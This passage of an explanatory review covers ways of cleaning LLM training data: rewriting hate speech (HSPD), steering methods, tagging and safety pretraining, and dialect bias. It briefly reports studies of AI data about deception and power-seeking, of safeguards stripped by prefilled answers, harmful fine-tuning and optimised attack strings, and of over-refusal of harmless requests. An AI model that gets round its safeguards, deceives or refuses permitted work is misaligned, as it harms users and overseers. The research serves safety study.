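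### Later experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment with a larger model. The closest test is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. It varied how much the data said about AI systems that behave badly, for example by deceiving people or seeking power, then gave each model the same fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option in 2,671 two-choice scenarios.

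| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 9% of training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Badly behaved AI added in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |

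When the bad examples were spread throughout training, the model started out worse than the one with unchanged data and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here. But the same kind of text made the final model worse when it came late in training, and adding good examples worked far better than adding bad ones. Each mixture had only one training run, so the four-point advantage over the filtered model could be due to chance, though the differences linked to timing are much larger.

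Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) also found a drawback to training only on safe text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe data was the most likely to respond to harmful prompts with harmful text. However, the other models were trained not on raw abuse but on harmful material that a language model had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals, some of it tagged with a marker. Probes separated safe from harmful text best when this material was present from the start of training, which fits Li and colleagues' account of how models learn to represent toxicity.

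Such effects may fade in longer training runs. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and gave copies of it different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy saw harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. After identical fine-tuning, it refused harmful requests about as often as a copy that had seen ordinary web text. DPO with UltraFeedback then lowered its refusal rate by 24.0 percentage points, compared with 32.2 for the other copy. The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly disappeared when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the earlier training.

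Developers can also use toxic text in training without teaching the model to imitate it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson and colleagues estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output, then train the model to give those tokens a lower probability. They tested this on Pythia-1B, a model about the size of Olmo-1B. The toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.85 with ordinary training, 0.69 after DPO, 0.51 with toxicity-filtered data and 0.10 with their method. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, a substantial increase that they attribute partly to the small training set.

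Coalson and colleagues conclude that their model had learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. Pushing its internal state towards the average state for toxic prompts had no effect, but pushing it the opposite way raised the toxicity probability to 1.0. The base model can therefore be far less toxic without any later steering, but someone with access to the weights could reverse the effect.

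## Rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it

Deleting a toxic document also deletes any facts, arguments or unusual language in it. Rewriting could keep these, which is why Arnett and colleagues had Llama rewrite the worst of their historical texts. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Wei Shao, Yihang Wang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences rewrote hate speech using a method they call hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification (HSPD), then trained models on the result.

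### How HSPD rewrites a text

HSPD uses two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A base model with 3 billion parameters writes the new text, and a toxic model with 0.5 billion parameters helps identify the words to avoid. The researchers fine-tuned the toxic model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, taken from the dataset that Longpre and colleagues used under the name DynaHate.

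The prompt tells the base model to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". It includes one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact", but no instruction to keep the author's tone or dialect.

As the base model writes, a procedure called soft contrastive decoding adjusts its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Before each token, the program takes five steps:

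1. It measures the distance between the two models' probabilities for the next token. This distance is δ.
2. It converts δ into a number α between 0 and 1, using the formula below.
3. It multiplies α by the number of tokens in the vocabulary and rounds up. The result, k, is the number of tokens to penalise, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary.
4. It compares the two models' probabilities for every token and selects the k tokens that the toxic model favours most relative to the base model.
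5. For each of these tokens, it subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from the base model's logit.

The formula is

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

A larger distance between the models therefore makes the program penalise more tokens and penalise each one more strongly.

Suppose δ is 1 and the vocabulary has ten tokens, so we must ignore the minimum of 10. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so α is 0.693 / 1.693, or 0.409. Multiplying by ten gives 4.09, so the program penalises five tokens. If one of them is an insult with a logit of 6 in the base model and 8 in the toxic model, its new logit is 6 − 0.409 × 8, or 2.73. A neutral word outside the five keeps its logit of 5. The penalty reduces the insult from 2.7 times as probable as the neutral word to about a tenth as probable.

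If δ were 0.1, α would be only 0.087. The program would penalise one token. If that token were the insult, it would still be 1.4 times as probable as the neutral word.

The method is "soft" only in a relative sense. With a δ of 1, the program could penalise about 61,000 of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, although most of them would have been improbable anyway. The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of the toxic model's logits would change every penalty but leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

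### Choosing among 18 candidates

The base model writes three versions of each text at each of six temperatures, which are settings for how random its choices are. The program then scores all 18 versions:

Score = λ · (1 − t) + (1 − λ) · s

Here t is the toxicity score from Detoxify, an open classifier, and s is the similarity in meaning between the new text and the original. Another model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine between the two lists. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives toxicity and similarity equal weight, and kept the version with the highest score.

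A weighted sum can favour a rewrite that has lost the original meaning. For example, a faithful rewrite with a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.80, while a vague one with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.66 scores 0.82. In *AMEND*, Wang (2026) criticises this kind of ranking and proposes minimum scores for meaning and fluency that a candidate must reach before its toxicity is considered.

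### The earlier methods

Shao and colleagues compared HSPD with three other methods:

- **DExperts**, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DExperts*, steers a model with two smaller ones, an expert trained on non-toxic comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. It multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to a power that sets the strength. With a power of 2, a word that the anti-expert considers three times as probable as the expert does becomes nine times less probable relative to a word on which they agree.
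- **LM-Steer**, from Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, changes the output embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model calculates each token's logit. It learns one matrix that shifts all of them away from toxic language, and an operator can adjust the strength of the shift.
- **UniDetox**, from Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, fine-tunes a model on synthetic text. To produce this text, the researchers trained a toxic copy of GPT2-XL and sampled text that the original considered more probable than the copy did. The result resembles news and sports reports and doesn't preserve the content of any existing document.

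Lu and colleagues also explain why fine-tuning on such text should reduce toxicity. If θ stands for a model's weights, then approximately

log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p_base(x)

The left side is the score used to select a text x. The right side measures how far training on x moves the weights in the opposite direction to toxic training. Training on a high-scoring text should therefore partly reverse the effect of toxic training. The approximation is reliable only when the two sets of weights are close together.

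### How much toxicity fell

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the rewritten hate speech and tested them with prompts from ToxiGen, the set of subtle attacks on minority groups. The "in-distribution" prompts concern the same subjects as the rewritten text, such as race and religion, while the "out-of-distribution" prompts concern physical and mental disabilities. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Detoxify.

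| Model and method | Toxicity probability, in-distribution | Toxicity probability, out-of-distribution | Perplexity of output | Share of distinct trigrams | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, unmodified | 0.54 | 0.40 | 17.53 | 0.46 | 31.81% |
| LM-Steer | 0.42 | 0.33 | 19.44 | 0.45 | 29.72% |
| DExperts | 0.48 | 0.36 | 18.12 | 0.46 | 30.83% |
| UniDetox | 0.42 | 0.25 | 11.30 | 0.37 | 31.61% |
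| HSPD | 0.18 | 0.19 | 21.45 | 0.22 | 30.83% |
| LLaMA2-7B, unmodified | 0.59 | 0.55 | 7.46 | 0.44 | 40.89% |
| LM-Steer | 0.46 | 0.41 | 11.62 | 0.38 | 41.02% |
| DExperts | 0.45 | 0.36 | 10.57 | 0.42 | 37.75% |
| UniDetox | 0.28 | 0.25 | 7.04 | 0.27 | 38.67% |
| HSPD | 0.16 | 0.18 | 18.42 | 0.21 | 38.60% |

HSPD produced the lowest toxicity on both models. The published abstract reports a fall "from 0.42 to 0.18" for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is the score with LM-Steer and UniDetox. The untreated model scored 0.54, so HSPD reduced its toxicity probability by 67%, more than the 57% the abstract implies.

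The comparison with DExperts is probably unfair, however. Lu and colleagues had tested DExperts without its expert and, to limit perplexity, ran it on GPT2-XL at the weakest of 20 strengths. Shao and colleagues report identical perplexity, diversity and MMLU accuracy for DExperts on that model, so they probably used the same setting. Since HSPD has higher perplexity than DExperts, a stronger DExperts setting would have made the comparison fairer.

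Both steering methods did much better in their original studies, which used non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and a slightly smaller model, GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues lowered the model's toxicity probability from 0.52 to 0.13 with DExperts, and Han and colleagues lowered it to 0.09 with LM-Steer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the prompts and the classifier were different.

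HSPD also had an advantage because Detoxify both selected the rewritten texts and scored the finished models. Training on texts that Detoxify rates as harmless could teach a model to avoid whatever Detoxify flags, including harmless words. Lu and colleagues repeated their tests with Perspective and still found a clear reduction in toxicity for UniDetox. Shao and colleagues report no such check for HSPD.

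### Which parts of the method matter

Shao and colleagues tested the parts of HSPD separately on GPT2-XL. In these tests, the base model generated one or three versions of each text at a single temperature.

| Method of rewriting | Toxicity probability, in-distribution | Perplexity of output | Share of distinct trigrams | Similarity to original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, one version | 0.48 | 15.82 | 0.32 | 0.845 |
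| Prompt, best of three | 0.48 | 15.34 | 0.34 | 0.866 |
| Prompt and soft contrastive decoding, one version | 0.26 | 15.89 | 0.32 | 0.847 |
| Prompt and soft contrastive decoding, best of three | 0.28 | 16.45 | 0.32 | 0.869 |

Soft contrastive decoding accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. Ranking the versions brought the text slightly closer to the original but did not make the model less toxic.

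The full method, with 18 versions at six temperatures, lowered the toxicity probability further, to 0.18, but it also raised perplexity from 16.45 to 21.45 and reduced the share of distinct trigrams from 0.32 to 0.22. Much of the damage to the model's output therefore came with this last step, so a developer might reasonably prefer the version that chooses from three candidates. The paper doesn't explain why the additional candidates had this effect. Higher temperatures may have produced blander or stranger rewrites, which Detoxify scored as less toxic.

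Soft contrastive decoding wasn't consistently better than ordinary contrastive decoding, which drops every improbable token and reweights all the others. On LLaMA2-7B, the ordinary method gave a toxicity probability of 0.15 and a perplexity of 14.75, both slightly better than HSPD's. On Falcon-7B, HSPD was clearly better, with a toxicity probability of 0.13 compared with 0.20.

The toxic model may also be unnecessary if the rewriting model is large enough. When Shao and colleagues used a base model with 7 billion parameters, contrastive decoding had almost no effect on toxicity and slightly reduced the quality of the text. A developer with a good rewriting model might therefore need only to prompt it.

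### What the models lost

The perplexity in these tables measures how predictable a model's output is to LLaMA2-7B, with higher values meaning less predictable text. After HSPD, perplexity rose by 22% for GPT2-XL and more than doubled for LLaMA2-7B. The share of distinct trigrams (sequences of three tokens) measures how varied a model's 25 continuations of a prompt are, and it fell by about half for both models.

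This loss of variety may explain part of the fall in toxicity. If 5% of a model's continuations were toxic, 25 independent continuations would have a 72% chance of including at least one toxic one. If the continuations were so alike that they amounted to only 12 independent ones, the chance would be 46%, even though the model's average toxicity had not changed.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on school and university subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. GPT2-XL's accuracy fell from 31.8% to 30.8%, but it started so close to 25% that there was little room for a larger drop. Accuracy fell more for more capable models, from 47.2% to 44.2% for LLaMA3.1-8B and from 49.4% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, while both models' toxicity probabilities fell to 0.20.

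Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity. They relied mainly on automatic measures and call for more systematic human evaluation, which could make the improvement look smaller. When Han and colleagues asked people to compare single continuations from LM-Steer and GPT-2, the raters judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of cases and GPT-2's in 19.0%, with ties in the rest.

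### Whether the meaning survives

The paper's own examples show several ways in which rewriting can go wrong:

- A complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses its meaning.
- A threat to stab a Muslim family became a wish to "intervene harshly", and the rewrite no longer mentioned that the family was Muslim.
- A remark about noisy Black women lost the word "black" but kept the complaint about noise.
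- An antisemitic claim about who is in charge became "the Jews have taken control". The slur disappeared, but the conspiracy theory remained.

Five published examples are too few to show how often such errors occur, but the last one reflects a basic conflict between HSPD's two aims. If a text is harmful because of what it claims, a rewrite can't both keep the meaning and remove the harm. Asking a model to do both encourages it to express the same prejudice politely, and a classifier that relies mostly on rude words may not flag the result.

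The fine-tuned models also sometimes endorsed toxic claims without using rude words. One ToxiGen prompt states that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it. After fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B continued it with "that's how I see it", which endorses the claim.

Dropping identity mentions could also make a model less likely to write about minority groups at all. This would appear as an improvement in one of the paper's measures, which is how often a model uses words from a list of toxic terms. Shao and colleagues report that these words became 40% less frequent in GPT2-XL's continuations of in-distribution prompts. They compiled the list from distinctive words in the original hate speech, and its 50 highest-ranked entries include "gay", "jews", "black", "good" and "love". Part of the 40% could therefore be a fall in harmless words and mentions of minorities.

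### Why this is not a test of pretraining

The experiment by Shao and colleagues doesn't test their claim that cleaning the data prevents a model from learning toxic language, because GPT2-XL and the other models had already finished pretraining on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 640 rewritten texts of at most 256 tokens each, or no more than about 164,000 tokens in total. This is post-training, much like the further training on non-toxic text that Gehman and colleagues tried in 2020. Post-training can make a model less toxic while leaving the weights that promote insults almost the same, as Lee and colleagues found with DPO.

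The source text also differed from a web corpus, which consists mostly of harmless pages, some with a few offensive words. This dataset consists of short pieces of hate speech. Rewriting might work better on a long article with one insult, because the insult would be a small part of its meaning.

The experiment also didn't compare rewriting with deletion, which would have required a model fine-tuned on harmless text of the same kind and length. Lu and colleagues ran a similar control for UniDetox, using ordinary text sampled from GPT2-XL. Fine-tuning on this text lowered GPT2-XL's own toxicity probability from 0.53 to 0.48, but hardly changed LLaMA2-7B's. So fine-tuning on any inoffensive text can reduce toxicity somewhat, though probably not enough to explain the results for HSPD.

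To support the claim about pretraining, researchers would have to train models from scratch on the original corpus, a rewritten version and a version without the toxic documents. Other researchers have trained models from scratch on rewritten web text, but Shao and colleagues' results can't show whether such training prevents a model from learning toxic language.

### Whether rewriting erases dialect

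The paper and its appendices include no test on African American English (AAE) or any other dialect. Several features of HSPD could push a text towards standard English, even when only one word in it is offensive.

The toxic model learned from informal, often misspelled comments, while the base model learned from a much wider range of text. The difference between their predictions therefore reflects informality as well as hostility. DExperts reduces this problem by training its expert on harmless comments from the same source as the toxic ones, so their shared style largely cancels out. When Liu and colleagues left the expert out, the toxicity probability rose from 0.13 to 0.19 and perplexity from 32 to 52. HSPD has no expert, and adding one could make its penalties more precise, provided that annotators had not labelled harmless AAE as toxic.

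The base model may also replace dialect without the toxic model's influence. The six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred standard English continuations even after AAE text, most strongly for sentences with features such as negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Shao and colleagues used a different model, but it would probably behave similarly when the prompt doesn't mention dialect.

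Ranking the rewrites could add to the bias. Lu and colleagues used the toxic-bert version of Detoxify, which gave AAE tweets toxicity scores 0.13 higher on average than standard English ones in Ghimire's test. If HSPD used the same version and the same gap applied to two rewrites of one text, the standard English rewrite would rank higher unless its similarity score was at least 0.13 lower. The gap may be smaller between texts with the same content.

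The similarity score is unlikely to prevent this, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish texts people had written before ChatGPT. The original and polished versions had a similarity above 0.95 in 87% of comparisons. Yet the writing became more uniform, and classifiers became worse at guessing the writers' age, gender and politics from it. The study didn't cover dialect, but it shows that a rewrite can lose much of the writer's personal style and still get a high similarity score.

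Shao and colleagues found that the rewritten hate speech had 12% fewer distinct words relative to its length. They expected this, because the method removes toxic words and "non-standard spellings". Their examples of words that disappeared include "mane" and "belike", which could be AAE spellings of "man" and "be like", but it is impossible to tell without the original sentences. "Pillow" and "waterfall" also disappeared, so some of the losses seem to be accidental.

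Rewriting may still be better than deletion for speakers of African American English, because a model would at least learn from the content of their writing. But it wouldn't learn their phrasing, so it would probably get no better at understanding the dialect.

A different prompt might avoid some of this loss. *AraDetox* (2026) prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite offensive posts in Gulf, Levantine, Egyptian and Standard Arabic while keeping the author's stance and criticism. A developer could similarly ask for a rewrite in the original dialect, though AAE speakers would have to check the results.

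Another option is to change as little as possible. Wang had a model rewrite offensive sentences in three ways, one of which replaced only the toxic words. The program chose this version in 57% of cases. Such small edits would leave most of a dialect's grammar and spelling intact.

### What it would cost to rewrite a corpus

Shao and colleagues don't report how much computing HSPD needed, but we can estimate it roughly from the size of its models. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on a token takes six. HSPD runs models with 3.5 billion parameters in total and writes 18 versions, so each token of rewritten text takes about 126 billion operations. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 42 billion per token. Rewriting a text would therefore take about three times as much computing as training such a model on it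 once.

The cost of rewriting depends mainly on how much text the developer rewrites. Rewriting 4.3% of a corpus, the share of toxic documents in GPT-2's training data, would add about 13% to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model if the developer wrote 18 versions of each document and the documents were of average length. Writing one version of each would add less than 1%. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed 78% of the documents in C4, and writing 18 versions of each of those would cost more than twice as much as training.

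These figures are probably too low, because they leave out reading the original texts and scoring the candidates, and because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. However, a developer could use the rewritten corpus to train several models.

Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Lu and colleagues needed about 4.4 hours on a single GPU to train UniDetox's toxic model and fine-tune four models on 640 synthetic texts. HSPD also used 640 texts for fine-tuning, so developers don't need to rewrite a whole corpus to get the reductions that Shao and colleagues measured.

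## Training from scratch on rewritten and labelled web text

Shao and colleagues tested rewritten text only in fine-tuning. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch on about 600 billion tokens. They compared raw web text with versions in which they had deleted, rewritten or labelled the harmful parts.

They targeted harmful content in general, including insults, slurs and hate speech as well as instructions for fraud or hacking, sexual material and dangerous medical advice. They mainly measured how often a model complies with harmful requests, and gave no separate rate for toxic language.

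### Sorting and rewriting the harmful pages

The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5. A page with nothing unsafe scores 0. Mild profanity or slang is enough for a 1, a stereotype or prejudiced remark for a 3, a slur for a 4, and hate speech or a threat for a 5.

They trained a small classifier on these scores and also had Qwen 2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, score pages using the same instructions. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. They had also tried Llama 3.1 but found it much too strict. For example, it gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "potential radiation exposure" from sunlight.

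The treatment of a page depended on its score:

- **Rewriting:** Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risk or the history behind the harmful material. The prompts asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child, usually for middle-school pupils. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusals:** A language model turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why.
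- **Moral education:** Llama then turned these dialogues into articles of the kind found on educational websites.

One original page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and website menus. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. The new text is arguably more informative, but the excerpt in the paper no longer mentions Duluth or 1920.

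These steps took a lot of computing compared with training such a small model. By the rule of thumb used for HSPD, writing the 100 billion tokens took about a quarter as much computing as training. Reading a token takes about as much computing as writing one, so if Qwen read the whole corpus, scoring took about 1.4 times as much as training. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, both steps together would add only about 4% to the computing used for training.

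### Labels as an alternative to deletion

Maini and colleagues also labelled harmful passages, which others had already tried with toxic language. In the earlier example, "loser" follows "you are such a" 4 times in 100. If every sentence starts with a marker for good or bad, the model learns that "loser" follows only the bad marker. It should then write almost no insults when the good marker comes before each prompt, although it has still learned the word. If the classifier missed one of the four insults, "loser" would follow the good marker about 1% of the time.

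Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using models of 124 million parameters and scoring each sentence with Detoxify. The average toxicity score of the models' output was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with markers. Models that saw the markers only in the last half or the last tenth of training did not score as low. That may help explain why labels hardly helped when Gehman and colleagues added them in further training of GPT-2.

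*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) used labels written in plain words. Its MEDA method puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.1" before a passage, and its INST method puts a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." INST lowered the toxicity probability by 61% on average, compared with 17% from replacing the most toxic 4% of passages with clean ones. Most of INST's reduction depended on putting the non-toxic sentence before the prompt when using the model. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that a user can also put the toxic sentence there and get toxic text.

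Maini and colleagues used a single tag for potentially unsafe content and inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of their length. A passage of 1,000 tokens would therefore contain about 50 tags. Harmless passages contain none, so the model learns to expect the tag when a text is harmful. A program called SafeBeam uses this expectation while the model writes:

1. The program keeps several unfinished versions of a reply and extends each one with several likely next tokens.
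2. For each extended version, the model calculates how probable it is that the tag would come next.
3. The program discards the half of the versions with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the versions that the model considers most probable overall, and repeats the process for the next token.

The program always discards half of the versions, however harmful or harmless they are, so if every version is harmful, it still keeps the least harmful half. SafeBeam is also a decoding-time method, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

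### What each change to the data achieved

The researchers gave every model the same chat training, including examples of refusals. They then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmless data like this often weakens a model's refusals, so this step tested how well the refusals lasted. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards, along with their accuracy on nine standard benchmarks.

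| Training data | Harmful answers | Benchmark average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Tags added | about 8% | not reported | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe, while each addition of transformed text made it safer. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. The last row seems to include SafeBeam, so the fall from 20% to 8% reflects changes to both the training data and how the model generates text.

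None of the changes damaged general ability much. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe pages risks a serious loss of factual knowledge, but their results don't show one. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 34.6% with deletion and 33.0% after they added the rewritten pages. Two of the nine benchmarks could hardly have shown any damage, because even the model trained on raw text scored close to chance on them.

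### Whether deletion really made the model less safe

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weak evidence that filtering is worse than doing nothing. It seems to come from one training run per corpus, and the filter was unusually strict, since a page could fail for containing slang.

Transformed text has a larger advantage over deletion, at 10 points for rewriting alone and 24 with the refusals and moral education. But Maini and colleagues didn't train a model on an equal amount of neutral text written by Llama. Llama's chat models have had safety training, so some of the gain may come from imitating their cautious style. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model should decline.

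The result is also consistent with the finding that filtering makes models write less toxic text. Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. measured how models continue a prompt before any chat training. A model can be less likely to insult people yet more likely to explain how to commit fraud when asked.

Rewriting did worse than deletion in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from the 4chan experiment. The researchers invented a small world of drugs and their effects. They treated statements about what a drug does as acceptable, even if the effect was harmful, but treated statements that start from a harmful effect and name a drug to cause it as unsafe. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and taught them to refuse unsafe questions. Then they tried to break the refusals, either by starting the model's answer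 for it or by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

| Training text | Unsafe answers, answer started for the model | Unsafe answers, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Unsafe statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |

Even after deletion, the models could often work out the unsafe answer by reversing an acceptable statement. The rewritten text supplied the answer directly, along with the warning. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of this fall was unavoidable because some of the ordinary questions were about side effects that the model had never read about.

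Rewriting therefore seems more promising for insults and most other toxic language, where the harm lies in the tone or attitude, than for dangerous knowledge, where it lies in the facts, but neither experiment tested this.

### Harmful answers before and after fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues also tested the models at earlier stages. Straight after pretraining, the model trained on raw text completed 44% of harmful prompts, and the fully treated model completed 11%. The paper describes all models' rates after chat training as near zero. It also reports that the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training, which implies a rate of about 10% beforehand. The fully treated model's rate rose only slightly.

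The tags had to be present from pretraining to have this effect. After the mathematics training, the model gave harmful answers about 30% of the time if the researchers had introduced the tags only in chat training, compared with about 8% if the tags were already in the pretraining data.

This protection did not withstand a deliberate attempt to remove it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the released model, SafeLM, on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. More than 75% of its answers to a separate set of harmful requests were then unsafe, as were more than 75% of the answers from a model with ordinary pretraining. With SafeBeam switched on, more than 60% of SafeLM's answers were still unsafe.

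The two teams disagree about whether the treatment makes a model refuse too often. Maini and colleagues tried 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found no loss of helpfulness. Li and colleagues tried 300 everyday requests, and SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of them, compared with 93.7% for their own standard model. SafeLM also followed precise instructions about half as often, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe over-refusal. However, the two models had different chat training, which could account for much of the gap. SafeLM's answers also beat a set of reference answers more often than the standard model's did, although SafeLM had trained on six times as much text.

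### When to introduce the transformed text

Maini and colleagues used the transformed text from the start of pretraining. In January 2026, Sam and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested whether to introduce it later. Their models also had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models added rewritten pages, refusals and tags to the safe pages after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth trained only on safe pages. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model.

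| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After chat training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attack with an optimised string of characters | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The early start worked best for steering with SafeBeam, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. Its average benchmark score was also slightly higher, at 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe pages only. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy was 12.7% with the early start and about 6% with the other two.

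The drawback of using the transformed text from the start of training was weaker protection in some conditions. With ordinary sampling, the model was less safe than one that first trained on safe pages for a while. With SafeBeam, it was more vulnerable to the optimised attack, in which a program searches for characters that make the model comply when added to a request. It also refused slightly more harmless requests with SafeBeam, although the answers it gave were more often helpful. With ordinary sampling, it refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

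Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons better once it has learned the basics of language, but they did not test this explanation. A later start also means less transformed text in total, but they point out that more transformed text did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 specialised chips. There seems to have been only one run per start time, so the small differences could be due to chance.

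The study didn't train a model on raw text, so it can't confirm that deletion is worse than leaving the corpus alone. It supports only the claim that, with ordinary sampling, training on transformed text makes a base model safer than deletion does.

### A verdict after every passage

SafeLM's tags appear at random, so a tag can come before the harmful words it is meant to mark. Li and colleagues instead used a small version of Qwen3Guard to classify each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and placed the verdict after the passage. After each unsafe verdict, they inserted the end-of-text marker so that the model would learn to stop. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this format and kept the format in its chat training.

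To test the model, they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let it continue.

| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in chat training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Labelling the pretraining text helped only when chat training taught the model to use the labels. Similarly, INST worked well only when the operator added the non-toxic sentence. A developer who deletes toxic text doesn't depend on a later step like these.

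The verdicts also offered little protection once an attacker controlled the model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful answers, it gave unsafe answers 7% of the time if they kept some safeguards of their own in place, and 79.5% of the time if they didn't. Nobody can impose those safeguards on a user who has the weights.

### Whether labels carry over the dialect problem

Both 2023 papers on labelling cite the harm that filtering does to minority groups as a reason to keep toxic text in the corpus. Labelling keeps African American English (AAE) in the training data, so a model can still learn to understand it. But the labels come from the same kinds of classifier that filtering uses, and a mistaken label could still affect what the model writes.

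Suppose a corpus contains 100 harmless sentences in AAE and 100 in white-aligned English. A classifier with the error rates that Sap and colleagues measured in 2019 would wrongly flag about 46 AAE sentences and 9 of the others. Deleting the flagged sentences would reduce AAE's share of the corpus from 50% to 37%. Labelling would keep all 200 sentences, but AAE would make up the same 37% of those labelled non-toxic and 84% of those labelled toxic. A model trained on the labelled corpus, with the non-toxic label in front of every prompt, would write AAE about as rarely as a model trained on the filtered corpus. It would also have learned to associate AAE with the toxic label.

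The toxicity labels in these experiments may be unreliable. INST used Perspective to label passages toxic at scores of 0.5 or higher. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, AAE tweets passed that score nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias could affect their method and note that the method works with any other classifier. Korbak and colleagues set their threshold at a toxicity probability of only about 0.0006, so many harmless sentences probably received the bad marker.

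The scoring instructions in *Safety Pretraining* could affect AAE even more directly. Because slang is enough for a score of 1, an ordinary forum post in the dialect could count as unsafe. Llama would then rewrite it as a lesson for schoolchildren, probably in standard English. A Black writer's post that uses a reclaimed slur could score 4 and become a dialogue in which someone makes an offensive request and is refused. The corpus may contain few such posts, since a classifier selected much of it as educational, and Deas and colleagues found that most quality filters favour white-aligned English.

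The verdicts in *Beyond Safe Data* could cause a similar problem for mentions of identity groups. If Qwen3Guard over-flags mentions of transgender people, as the audit by Stranisci and colleagues suggests, a model trained on its verdicts might learn to stop writing when the subject comes up.

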